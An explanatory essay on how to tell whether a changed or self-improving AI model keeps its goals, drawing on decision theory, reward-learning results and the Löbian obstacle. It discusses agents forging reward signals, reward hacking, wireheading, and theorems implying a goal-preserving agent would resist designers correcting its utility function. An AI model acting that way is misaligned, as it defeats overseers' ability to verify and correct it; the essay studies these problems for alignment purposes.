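# How to tell whether a changed AI model still has the same goals

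## Three standards for saying that a changed model has the same goals

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers set by a training process, rather than from rules that somebody wrote. Developers constantly compress models to run on cheaper hardware, train them further on new examples, or replace them with newer versions, and AI models now do part of this work themselves. After any such change, somebody has to judge whether the new version still pursues the same goals as the old one. This is harder than judging whether it is still as capable, because tests can score capability, but people have to infer goals from choices, and two systems can make the same choices while pursuing different goals.

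We could use any of three standards to judge whether a changed model has the same goals. The strictest requires the new version to compute exactly the same function as the old one. A looser standard requires only that the two behave alike on the inputs someone has tested. The third requires that whatever encoded the old version's goals still be present in the new one and play the same role. These standards can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same change, and it is not obvious which one to use.

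The choice now matters in practice because AI's share of the work of building AI grew quickly in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates its research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to no human involvement. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* in September that, by the company's own figures, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude does not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. OpenAI says that it has an automated "research intern", which also works under human direction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*

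The one substantial outside check so far is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can verify only some of METR's findings, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A few days later, Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Human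 researchers remain in control of the process, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes in its account of METR's findings, so they need to know what to check.

### A chess program and the terms it needs

A chess program can illustrate the whole problem. Its input is a position, plus any game history the rules make relevant, and its output is a move. (For a chatbot, the input is the conversation so far and the output is the next stretch of text.) Suppose the program contains a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a procedure feeds the network positions from recorded games, compares its estimate of who will win with the actual result, and adjusts each weight slightly to improve the estimate. The training distribution is the range of positions used in training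 and how often each occurs. It includes many positions from common openings but very few with three white knights on the board.

The program's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, which here means choosing a move based on the position. Its goal is what those choices are directed at, presumably winning. Formal work treats a goal as preferences over outcomes and often writes it as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. A win might get 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1.

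The sizes of these numbers matter as well as their order. Suppose the program can either take a certain draw or play a risky line that it wins 40% of the time and loses 60% of the time. The risky line has an expected utility of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which is worse than the draw's 0, so the program takes the draw. If someone lowers the value of a draw to −0.5, wins still rank above draws and draws above losses, but the program now plays the risky line. The edit has changed the goal a little, even though the program would play the same move as before in most positions.

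No program can follow every line of play to the end of the game, so this one looks a limited number of moves ahead and falls back on the network's estimate after that. Write e(s) for the estimate in position s, from the point of view of the player to move, s·a for the position after move a, and d for the depth of the search. Then the value of a position is

V(s, 0) = e(s), and V(s, d) = the maximum over moves a of −V(s·a, d − 1),

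with the utility function supplying the value wherever the game has ended. The minus sign is there because what is good for the opponent is bad for the program. The policy is to play the move that attains the maximum. Three ingredients therefore go into it: the utility function, the estimate e and the depth d. Changing any of them can change the moves, and only the first is the goal.

Now let the developers make three changes, each producing a successor, meaning a version that results from a change and replaces the earlier one.

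They begin by rewriting the code so that the same search finishes in half the time. Every move stays as it was.

Next they give the program far more computing power so it can search eight moves ahead instead of six. In some position, a pawn looks safe to capture at depth six, but the search at depth eight shows that capturing it loses the queen. The old version takes the pawn and the new one doesn't. The program now plays different moves, but the code that scores a finished game is the same.

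Finally, they remove the search and retrain the network to choose moves directly, using the winners' moves from a large collection of amateur games. In these games, the side with more pieces nearly always went on to win. The successor plays well. Training may have produced a network that plays for checkmate, or one that plays for material and gets checkmate as a by-product. Both aims lead to the same move in almost every position the network has encountered, but they lead to different moves when giving up the queen forces mate. The code no longer includes a line that scores finished games, so nobody can tell which aim the network has by reading it.

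### The standards in words and symbols

Write f for the old version and g for its successor.

**Exact functional equivalence** requires that f(x) = g(x) for every possible input x, including inputs that nobody will ever try. If a version chooses its output partly at random, as chatbots usually do, f(x) stands for the probabilities of the possible outputs, and these must match. Even a trivial difference on a single input is a failure. The faster chess program passes, the deeper one fails in the position with the pawn, and the retrained one almost certainly fails on some input.

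The standard requires identical outputs and nothing else. A table listing the old program's move for every position would pass, even though it does no searching and has no entry for the value of checkmate. (Whether the table has the same goal as the program, or any goal, is a philosophical question.) Two networks that pass can also stop matching after further training. They may compute the same function with different weights, and because training acts on the weights, training both on the same new games can make their outputs differ.

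**Behavioural equivalence on tested inputs** requires agreement on a finite sample x₁, …, xₙ:

(number of i for which f(xᵢ) = g(xᵢ)) / n ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is a small error that the tester is willing to accept. For outputs such as long texts, where exact identity is too much to ask, the tester replaces equality with some measure of closeness. Failure is then a matter of counting. With 10,000 test positions and ε = 0.01, a successor may differ on 100 of them and pass, and at 101 it fails.

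The result depends heavily on the tester's choices. If the deeper search changes one move in ten, it produces about 1,000 disagreements and fails badly. If the tester instead compares the results of whole games against the same opponents, the deeper version may well pass, since it should mostly win where the old one won. The retrained program can pass easily even when single moves are compared. If it differs from its predecessor only where a queen sacrifice forces mate, and one position in 2,000 is of that kind, the test finds about five disagreements.

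Sampling test positions in proportion to how often they occur measures frequency-weighted agreement. Stake-weighted agreement, which also weights each case by what is at risk in it, can be far lower.

Even the five disagreements would be weak evidence of different goals, because a difference in skill could also produce them. A program that keeps its queen when it could have forced mate may be playing for material, or it may equally be playing for mate and have missed the combination.

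**Preservation of goal representations** requires that the internal structures that encode the system's goal are still present and still have the same causal role. Let z(f) be the part of the old version f that encodes its goal. For the structures to count as present, the successor g must have a counterpart z(g), and there must be a translation τ such that z(g) = τ(z(f)). For them to have the same causal role, overwriting z(f) with some other content z′ and z(g) with τ(z′) must make both versions pursue the same new goal.

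In the searching program, z is the rule that gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If we reverse the signs for both players, the old program tries to get itself checkmated, and the deeper version does the same more skilfully. The deeper version therefore passes the third standard, although it failed the first and possibly the second.

A successor can fail this standard by losing the structure, or by keeping it but no longer using it for the same purpose. A scoring rule may remain in the file without being called, or another part of the program may use it for something else, such as deciding when to resign. An examiner who checks only that the structure is present will miss both of these cases, which is why the standard includes the intervention. But the intervention brings back some of the second standard's problem, because the examiner has to find out what a version pursues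 after the overwriting by watching its behavior on finitely many inputs.

### Why none of them settles the matter

Exact equivalence seems to rule out any improvement that changes a decision, leaving only savings of time and memory, as in the first change to the chess program. That may be enough for a company that wants a cheaper copy of a finished model. But it looks useless for a self-improving AI, a system that changes itself or builds its successor to become more capable, because such a system can't make better decisions without making different ones. If capable agents do tend to protect their goals, as Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, a self-improving AI would need a way to tell harmless policy changes from harmful ones, and both kinds fail the test f(x) = g(x).

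The second standard covers only the situations somebody tested. There are more than 10⁴⁰ legal chess positions, so even a test of ten billion leaves out nearly all of them. If the tester draws positions at random from the same distribution that the program will face in use, a high score makes a high rate of agreement in use likely, but it is little evidence about any particular rare position. There is also reason to expect disagreement in rare positions, because training corrects a network on the positions in its data, and most often on the common ones. This pushes two versions that learned from similar games towards the same moves in familiar positions, but little or nothing pushes them together where the data are thin. Two versions can therefore agree on nearly every test position and still disagree sharply in a situation that comes up once, and their agreement in testing is no evidence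 that this situation is unimportant.

The third standard is the natural choice because it allows the moves to change as long as the aim stays the same, but it assumes that the examiner can find an aim. In the searching program, a programmer wrote the aim and can point to it. The retrained network has only weights, perhaps many millions of them. Its aim may be spread across so many weights that no one can isolate it, or the network may have nothing that should be called an aim, just a large stock of habits that together win chess games. In either case, the examiner has no z to compare and cannot say whether the aim is the same.

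The retrained program fails exact equivalence, but its developers can learn almost nothing from that, because the deeper search also failed and was harmless. The program passes the behavioural test. The developers cannot yet say whether it meets the third standard, and they still do not know whether it is playing to win.

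## Decision theory on keeping preferences while the policy changes

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, separates an agent's preferences from everything else that affects its choices. A programmer had written that separation into the code of the searching chess program, so the developers could deepen the search and still say what the program's goal was. The theory makes the same separation for any agent that maximises expected utility, and it gives exact conditions under which two different utility functions express the same preferences. Inferring preferences from choices is much harder. Most theorems about this problem show what can't be inferred, which helps explain why the retrained chess program was so difficult to judge.

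### The courier

Imagine a software agent that runs a courier service. Write A for the set of options open to it, P(o | a) for the probability it assigns to outcome o if it takes option a, and u(o) for the utility of that outcome. The agent takes the option with the highest expected utility,

EU(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · u(o).

An agent's utility function u, beliefs P, options A, and search (the procedure it uses to look through A for the best option) together determine what it does.

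A change in an agent's beliefs, options or search can change its policy while u stays fixed. Suppose u counts deliveries. The hill road always allows 10, and the valley road allows 16 when it is dry and none when it floods. An agent that puts the chance of a flood at 50% expects 8 deliveries from the valley road, so it takes the hill road. If a better forecast lowers its estimate to 25%, it expects 12 from the valley road and switches. A new bridge could change the policy by adding an option, and a faster planner could change it by finding an existing option that the old planner missed.

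In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) separate changes to an agent's policy from changes to its utility function, and prove when a self-modifying agent would choose to keep its utility function. In their example of a changed utility function, an agent playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. After the replacement, the agent has no reason to win.

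That change is easy to recognise because people can read the utility function. Changes are harder to recognise when people see only the choices. The table below lists four things a courier might do and what each produces. A "delivered" signal is the message that normally reaches the dispatch office when a parcel arrives.

| Option | Deliveries | "Delivered" signals |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 | 0 |
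| Deliver | 10 | 10 |
| Forge signals | 0 | 100 |
| Faster route | 14 | 14 |

At first, the only options are to idle or to deliver. One courier's utility function counts deliveries and another's counts signals. Both deliver, because delivering scores 10 and idling scores 0. As long as every delivery produces one signal and nothing else produces any, the two utility functions give the same number for every outcome. The couriers would therefore also make the same risky choices, and the office could watch them for years without learning which courier has which utility function.

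Then both couriers become more capable and discover that they can write to the dispatch log. Forging signals is worth 0 to the courier that counts deliveries, so it carries on as before. Forging is worth 100 to the courier that counts signals, so it stops delivering parcels. Nobody edited either utility function; the two had differed from the start, but the difference only became visible once the couriers could forge signals.

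If both couriers start with the original two options and then get a better map that adds the faster route, both will take it, because it yields 14 deliveries and 14 signals. They will then turn at different corners than before and reach different doors at different times. A tester who compares each courier's new version with the old one step by step will find disagreement nearly everywhere, though no preference has changed.

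So neither a change in behaviour nor the lack of one shows whether goals have changed. The courier with the better map values exactly what it valued before, yet it fails exact functional equivalence and a behavioural test that compares individual steps. Conversely, if someone had swapped one courier for the other before forging was possible, the swap would have passed every behavioural test. If neither planner could represent forging as an option, the swap would also have passed exact functional equivalence, but the couriers would still have behaved differently once someone improved their planners.

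Researchers have trained actual agents with the same kind of ambiguity, for instance on the video game CoinRun. The thought experiment assumes that "delivery" refers to the same events before and after a change, but a change of world model could make that assumption false.

### Utility functions that express the same preferences

An examiner who could read both utility functions would still have to decide which differences between them count. Multiplying u by a positive number and adding a constant makes no difference. If u′ = αu + β with α > 0, then

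Σₒ P(o | a) · u′(o) = α · EU(a) + β,

so whichever option had the highest expected utility still has it, whatever the agent believes. A chess program that scores a win as 100, a draw as 50 and a loss as 0 has the same preferences as one that scores them as 1, 0 and −1. In both, the draw lies halfway between a loss and a win. The earlier edit that lowered the draw to −0.5 put it only a quarter of the way up, which is why it changed the program's preferences.

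Many AI systems learn from a reward function, which can pay out at every step. In reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, R(s, a, s′) is the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. The agent maximises the sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ times its size and γ, the discount, is usually a little below 1. Rewards can also differ harmlessly in a less obvious way. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a designer can choose any function Φ of the state, known as a potential, and replace R with

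R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

without changing which policies are optimal. This is potential-based reward shaping.

This works because the potentials of the states in the middle cancel when the extra terms are added up along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Step t contributes γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − γᵗΦ(sₜ), so each of those potentials appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, leaving γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect the starting state, and with discounting, γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. Without discounting, the designer has to give the final state a potential of zero. In both cases, the extra terms change every policy's total reward by the same amount.

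Suppose the courier gets a reward of 1 per delivery and its designer wants to encourage it earlier in the process. Let Φ be 0.5 for each parcel on board, and ignore discounting. The courier now gets 0.5 for picking up a parcel and another 0.5 for delivering it (1 for the delivery minus 0.5 for the parcel leaving the van), so a completed delivery still totals 1. It loses 0.5 if it dumps the parcel instead. But if the designer rewards pickups and forgets to penalize dumping, the courier may do best by loading and dumping the same parcel all day.

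Something close to this happened to Randløv and Alstrøm in 1998, when they rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal and did not penalise it for cycling away. Klassen (2016), in a set of lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. In the slides' simplified version, each step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward step, a step forward and a step back together give 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can keep gaining reward by repeating them. If the designer instead uses a potential that rises by 3 with each forward step, the step back loses an extra 3, and the two steps together give 2 − 4 = −2.

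Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner with shaped rewards makes the same updates as one that gets the ordinary rewards but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. Shaping is therefore more like changing the chess program's estimate e than changing its goal.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, potential shaping and positive scaling are the only reward changes that never make the resulting policy suboptimal. More changes are safe when the environment is known. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows that two reward functions rank all policies the same way in a known environment if and only if they differ by some combination of potential shaping, positive scaling, and redistribution of rewards that leaves the expected reward of each action in each state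 unchanged. Redistribution includes changing the rewards for transitions that cannot happen, since these don't affect the expected reward.

The two couriers are an example of this. While nobody could forge a signal, the reward assigned to a forged one made no difference, so rewarding signals was equivalent to rewarding deliveries. The equivalence ended when forging became possible. Whether two reward functions express the same preferences can therefore depend on what the agent is able to do, which complicates certifying a goal before a capability gain and relying on the certificate afterwards.

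### What choices reveal about preferences

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how precisely it can identify that function with unlimited data. No number of demonstrations can distinguish between reward functions that lead to the same behaviour, so the important question is how many reward functions fit the behaviour observed.

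That depends on how the agent chooses. If it always takes the best action, an observer can learn which action is best but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational agent reveals more because its mistakes follow a pattern. It takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × advantage), where the advantage is the action's value minus the best action's value and β measures how reliably the agent chooses well. It makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so an observer who knows β can work out the advantages from the error rates. Skalse and colleagues proved that these advantages determine the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. They still don't separate the couriers when the options are the original ones, because both would lose 10 by idling and so would idle by mistake equally often.

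The same paper has a stronger result for an observer who infers rewards in one environment and uses them in another. Suppose the observer's method cannot detect redistribution, which is true of every method that works from these policies. Then for any values assigned to the actions whose consequences differ between the two environments, some reward function produces those values in the new environment and also fits all the old data. In the courier example, suppose the courier could always "write to the log", but this action used to produce an error message and now produces 100 signals. Ten years of faithful deliveries would be consistent with the courier placing any value on that action now.

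The result relies on rewards that can depend on the state the agent arrives in. If they depend only on the state it leaves and the action it takes, redistribution isn't possible. But a courier's goal presumably concerns what its actions bring about, so the pessimistic version seems relevant here. In many applications, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays fixed, because the candidate reward functions then often lead to the same policy. For a self-improving AI, the environment won't stay fixed in the relevant sense, since new capabilities change what its actions can do.

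More varied tests help. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and an agent that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent goes to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. An examiner can create that situation deliberately by blocking A, or by offering a courier the chance to forge signals in a simulation. Observing optimal behaviour in a wide enough range of environments removes this kind of ambiguity, but the examiner has to think of the right environments and the agent has to choose optimally in them.

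Dropping the assumption of optimal choice makes the problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns it into a policy, π = p(R). The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. They wanted to infer human preferences, but the mathematics applies to any agent. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. For example, a courier that delivers parcels may want to deliver them and plan well, want nothing and follow a fixed routine, or want to prevent deliveries and plan so badly that it always makes the worst possible choice.

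The last account is about as simple as the sensible one when complexity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measured it, by the length of the shortest program that generates the planner and reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives takes very little extra code. Some trivial accounts are close to the shortest possible, such as a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that chooses the highest immediate reward. These results hold for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the trivial ones, because specifying human biases takes a lot of information and people often disagree about what is rational. If they are right, an observer who prefers simple explanations still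 needs assumptions about what the agent is likely to want or how well it plans. Observing the policy cannot supply these. The chess developers had the same problem when their retrained program kept its queen.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the whole policy, and exact functional equivalence compares only policies. If two versions have identical outputs, any pair (p, R) that fits one also fits the other. A proof of equivalence therefore rules out any behavioural reason, within that set of capabilities, for assigning them different goals, but it does not establish what their goal is. People who examine an AI model have one advantage over this observer, because they can also inspect its weights and training data and intervene on its internal workings.

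### Measuring how far apart two reward functions are

Sometimes developers do have two reward functions to compare, perhaps because they trained one on human ratings before an update and another afterwards. Comparing the raw numbers won't do. Doubling every reward changes the numbers a great deal and the preferences not at all, while reversing the sign of very small rewards barely changes the numbers and turns the preferences upside down. Gleave and colleagues designed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) that ignores the harmless differences. It begins by replacing each reward function with a standard version,

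C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. If someone has shaped R with a potential, the extra terms cancel, so R and all its shaped versions have the same C(R). The examiner then draws transitions from some chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution, computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards, and takes

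D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

Correlation ignores shifts and positive scaling. The distance is 0 for equivalent reward functions and 1 for exactly opposed ones.

Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits the damage from optimising the wrong reward function, even in environments that nobody has tested. Judged by R, the policy that is optimal for the other reward function loses at most

16 K ‖R‖₂ D / (1 − γ),

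where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the rewards. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability with which either optimal policy makes it.

The courier example shows how much the bound depends on K. For a single choice with no later consequences, γ is 0 and standardising only subtracts a constant, so D depends only on ρ, the correlation between deliveries and signals. If the coverage distribution includes only idling and delivering, D is 0. If it includes idling, delivering and forging equally often, ρ is about −0.42 and D is about 0.84. If forging comes up only once in 100,000 draws, with the rest split evenly between idling and delivering, D falls to about 0.03, although an agent that maximises signals still makes no deliveries. The theorem still holds, but K is now 100,000, so the bound allows a loss of hundreds of thousands of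 deliveries when the courier could lose at most 10. A small distance is therefore reassuring only if the coverage distribution gives substantial weight to whatever an optimiser would do.

Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that EPIC measures the wrong thing. They want a distance to control the worst-case loss over all pairs of policies, including those that are not optimal, and they show that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on that loss as they define it. Their own distances give both, so a large STARC distance is evidence of a real difference. (Almost all pairs of reward functions lie near 0.5 on the version used in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), so a distance of 0.5 means that two reward functions are roughly unrelated, not that they half agree.)

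The drawback is that a STARC distance applies only to the environment it was computed for. Gleave and colleagues pointed out that no distance can give a lower bound in every environment, because all policies do equally well in an environment that changes at random whatever the agent does. STARC avoids this problem by using the dynamics of a particular environment. But a STARC distance between the two couriers, computed before forging was possible, would be exactly 0.

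EPIC does not depend on the dynamics, so it can cover transitions that are impossible today but may become possible after a capability gain. This seems to make it the better choice for judging a self-improving AI. However, *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC evaluates learned reward functions outside their training distribution, where their values are inaccurate. For example, a reward model that was never trained on forged signals may assign one an arbitrary reward.

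Any distance the developers use compares reward functions that they can evaluate. If they train two versions of a network on the same reward function, the distance is 0 even if the two networks learned to pursue different goals.

### Networks with no separate utility function

A sceptic could object that nobody is building agents like these. Like the retrained chess program, a trained network has no part labelled u, and it may not be this kind of agent. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) report Eric Drexler's view that even a very advanced AI need not plan towards a goal, because increasingly automated research and development could become superhuman without containing any agent. They contrast this with the worry of Nick Bostrom and the writer Gwern that developers will have strong incentives to turn specialised tools into agents, and they add that a system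 of tools might behave like an agent even if none of its components does.

A utility function helps the examiner identify a system's goals only if it predicts choices that the examiner did not use to construct it. As Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on self-modification, any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns the highest value to whatever that policy does. If such a function counted as the system's goal, every change in behaviour, including the courier's faster route, would count as a change of goal, and preferences could not be distinguished from policy.

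A weaker version of the distinction that doesn't require a separate component may survive. We could say that a system values deliveries rather than signals if, across many sets of options, its choices depend on its beliefs about deliveries and not on its beliefs about signals alone. An examiner could tell the system that the signal log is broken, or that it can forge entries, and see whether its choices change. A network could pass this test without storing a utility function. Its choices could also fit no stable set of preferences, for example if they depend on the wording of the request. In that case, I don't think decision theory can settle whether a change preserved the system's goal.

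The objection does limit what decision theory offers to developers who want to improve a network and keep its goal. With the courier, they can leave the utility function u alone and work on the map or the planner. When they retrain a network, they adjust weights that may serve its values, beliefs and planning together, and the theory doesn't identify which weights to protect. The objection does less to weaken the negative results, because they don't depend on the utility function being hidden or mixed in with other functions. Each courier has an explicit, separate utility function, and the dispatch office still can't tell the couriers apart by watching them deliver parcels.

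## Theory of what a self-modifying agent can know about its successor

An agent that rewrites itself seems better placed than an outside observer to know whether its successor will have the same goal, because it can read its own utility function and choose what to change. Theorists have stated the exact conditions under which some idealised agents would want their successors to keep their goal. It is much harder for an agent to find out whether a particular successor has kept it, especially when the successor is more capable than the agent.

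### Why an agent would protect its goal

In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. For example, an AI courier that wants parcels delivered can predict that a successor with no interest in parcels will deliver fewer of them, so building that successor is a bad move by the courier's current goals. Omohundro called such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them.

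He allowed for exceptions, and it's easy to construct one. Suppose a blackmailer can read the courier's code and threatens to burn its van unless it hands over half the parcels. If the courier rewrites itself to value refusing threats more than delivering parcels, the blackmailer can see that a threat would fail and has no reason to make one. The courier then delivers more parcels because it changed its utility function. This works only because the blackmailer responds to the courier's utility function as well as to its actions.

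Everitt and colleagues turned the argument into theorems. In their model, each action determines both what the agent does in the world and which policy it will use at the next step. The agent can install any policy at any time. Installing a new utility function has much the same effect, because the agent will then follow a policy that suits the new function. Whether the agent installs a harmful policy depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing it.

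- A **hedonistic** value function scores each future step by whatever utility function the agent will have by then.
- An **ignorant** value function uses the present utility function, but predicts the future as if the present policy would stay in charge.
- A **realistic** value function uses the present utility function and takes into account that the newly installed policy will choose the later actions.

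Suppose a courier gets a utility of 0.5 for each day of deliveries and 0 for each idle day, with a discount γ of 0.9. Delivering every day is worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5. Today the courier can make its deliveries and also replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, as the chess agent with the buggy interface did. Let's say it would idle from tomorrow. The three value functions score the choice like this:

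| Value function | Keep the utility function | Replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 |

The theorems generalise the table. Every hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that is always at its maximum. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it modifies itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later installs also acts optimally under the original utility function.

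The proof for realistic agents is by contradiction. Suppose an agent that acts optimally installs a policy that would act suboptimally after some observation the agent considers possible. The agent could have taken the same action in the world and kept its old policy, which would have done equally well after every other observation and strictly better after that one. Installing the new policy was therefore not optimal, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies at each later step.

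Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent's value function accounts for the future effects of the change and evaluates them with the current utility function. Intelligence alone does not make self-modification harmless, because a very capable hedonistic agent would find a way to abandon its goal sooner than a less capable one.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved a similar result. His agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. If its discount rate is constant and the environment can neither read nor write its program, it never changes its policy. Everitt and colleagues removed the requirement of strict improvement, so their realistic agent can break ties in any way without harm. They point out that Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, since an agent that doesn't change its policy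 when options tie can't damage itself through indifference.

In both results, the agent preserves whatever goal it has. If the designers got the utility function wrong and want to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they meant the utility function to improve as the agent learns, the agent will prefer to become one that no longer learns. The theorems also don't rule out an agent tampering with its inputs. The courier that counts "delivered" signals would preserve its utility function and then forge signals.

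These theorems are an odd way to study self-improvement because their agents have almost nothing to improve. A policy in this framework specifies an action for every possible history of observations, so it already accounts for everything the agent will ever learn. An optimal agent might rewrite itself to run faster, but it can't find a better policy. A self-improving AI would start with a suboptimal policy and build a successor that chooses actions the original AI could not have found.

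### Trusting a successor whose actions are unpredictable

A self-modifying agent can't approve a smarter successor by predicting what it will do. If the agent could predict every move of a better chess player, it could play those moves itself and be just as good. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares studied how an agent could reason reliably about far more intelligent future versions of itself. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked that it is hard to write characters smarter than their author.

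Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to illustrate the problem. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through lines of play, so they had good reason to believe that it was trying to win and reasoning effectively to that end. A single player who decides to think for another minute faces the same problem. The player doesn't know what the extra thoughts will be, but has to expect them to aim at winning, or there would be no point in having them.

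The agent therefore needs to prove a general statement about its successor, that every action the successor takes is good by the agent's present goal. Arbital expresses this as a rule that an agent should mention its successor's actions only inside quantifiers, such as "every action that the successor takes". To prove such a statement, the agent has to reason about how the successor chooses its actions.

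### The Gödel machine and the Löbian obstacle

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a design that requires this proof before every change. The machine runs an initial program while searching for proofs about its own code. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite increases its expected utility. It calculates expected utility with its current utility function, so, as Hibbard notes, it can replace that function only after proving that the replacement is useful according to the current one.

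This requirement causes no special difficulty when the rewrite makes a sorting routine faster, but it does when the successor will also act based on proofs, including ones its predecessor hasn't found.

Let T be the formal theory in which the agent writes its proofs, consisting of the axioms of arithmetic and a description of the agent's environment. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". Proofs can be coded as numbers, so □φ is a statement about numbers and can appear in proofs in T. Let G(a) mean that action a is good by the agent's goal. The predecessor and successor both take an action only if T proves that it is good, but the successor has a faster computer and finds more proofs.

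1. By reading the successor's code, the predecessor can prove that if the successor takes a, then □G(a).
2. It wants to prove that if the successor takes a, then G(a).
3. To get there it needs □G(a) → G(a): if T proves that a is good, then a is good.

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that a theory like T can't justify that last step in general, even though the predecessor already relies on T for everything it does. **Löb's theorem** states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

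The proof uses a sentence ψ, constructed by a standard technique in logic, that is equivalent to "if T proves ψ, then φ". If T proves ψ, it also proves that it proves ψ, and from these it proves φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ. Suppose that T also proves □φ → φ. Then it proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. T therefore proves ψ, and so it proves φ.

So the predecessor, reasoning in T, can prove □G(a) → G(a) only when T already proves G(a). If it could prove □G(a) → G(a) for every action, T would prove that every action is good, including the disastrous ones. The predecessor could still verify a particular action by finding the proof of G(a) itself, but it can't check the successor's actions one at a time when the successor is more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem, the Löbian obstacle, in 2013. They were looking for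 "tiling" agents, which approve successors built on the same principles as themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

A predecessor can trust a successor that uses T if its own theory is stronger, consisting of T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true. But that successor can extend the same trust only to a successor with a theory weaker than T. Each generation therefore has to reason with a weaker theory than the one before, which is a problem for an agent that modifies itself in order to improve.

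Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss Benja Fallenstein's remedy, in which every generation uses the same theory but trusts it slightly less than fully. The remedy adds a constant K to the theory, standing for an unspecified number of steps. For each statement φ(K), it also adds the axiom that if K is greater than 0 and the theory proves φ(K), then φ(K − 1) is true. Because the axiom only gives φ(K − 1), not φ(K) itself, Löb's theorem doesn't cause trouble.

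Suppose φ(K) means that no parcel will go missing for the next K steps. The successor takes over one step from now and acts only if it has proved that no parcel will go missing for K steps after the handover. The predecessor can rely on only K − 1 of those steps. Adding the step before the handover gives K steps, which is what the predecessor had to prove. The successor can use the same theory to approve its own successor, and nothing gets weaker from one generation to the next.

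An agent has to limit its trust in its successors, or it can fall into the "procrastination paradox" that Fallenstein and Soares described in 2014. In the paradox, an agent must make sure someone eventually presses a button, with no deadline. It reasons that its successor will either press the button or prove that a later successor will, so it can safely leave the job for later. Every successor reasons the same way, and nobody presses the button. Fallenstein's constant K blocks this reasoning if the goal is to press the button within K steps, because K might be 0, and then the agent would have to press it now. The drawback is that an agent relying only on this general trust can't leave the job to a successor that would do it better.

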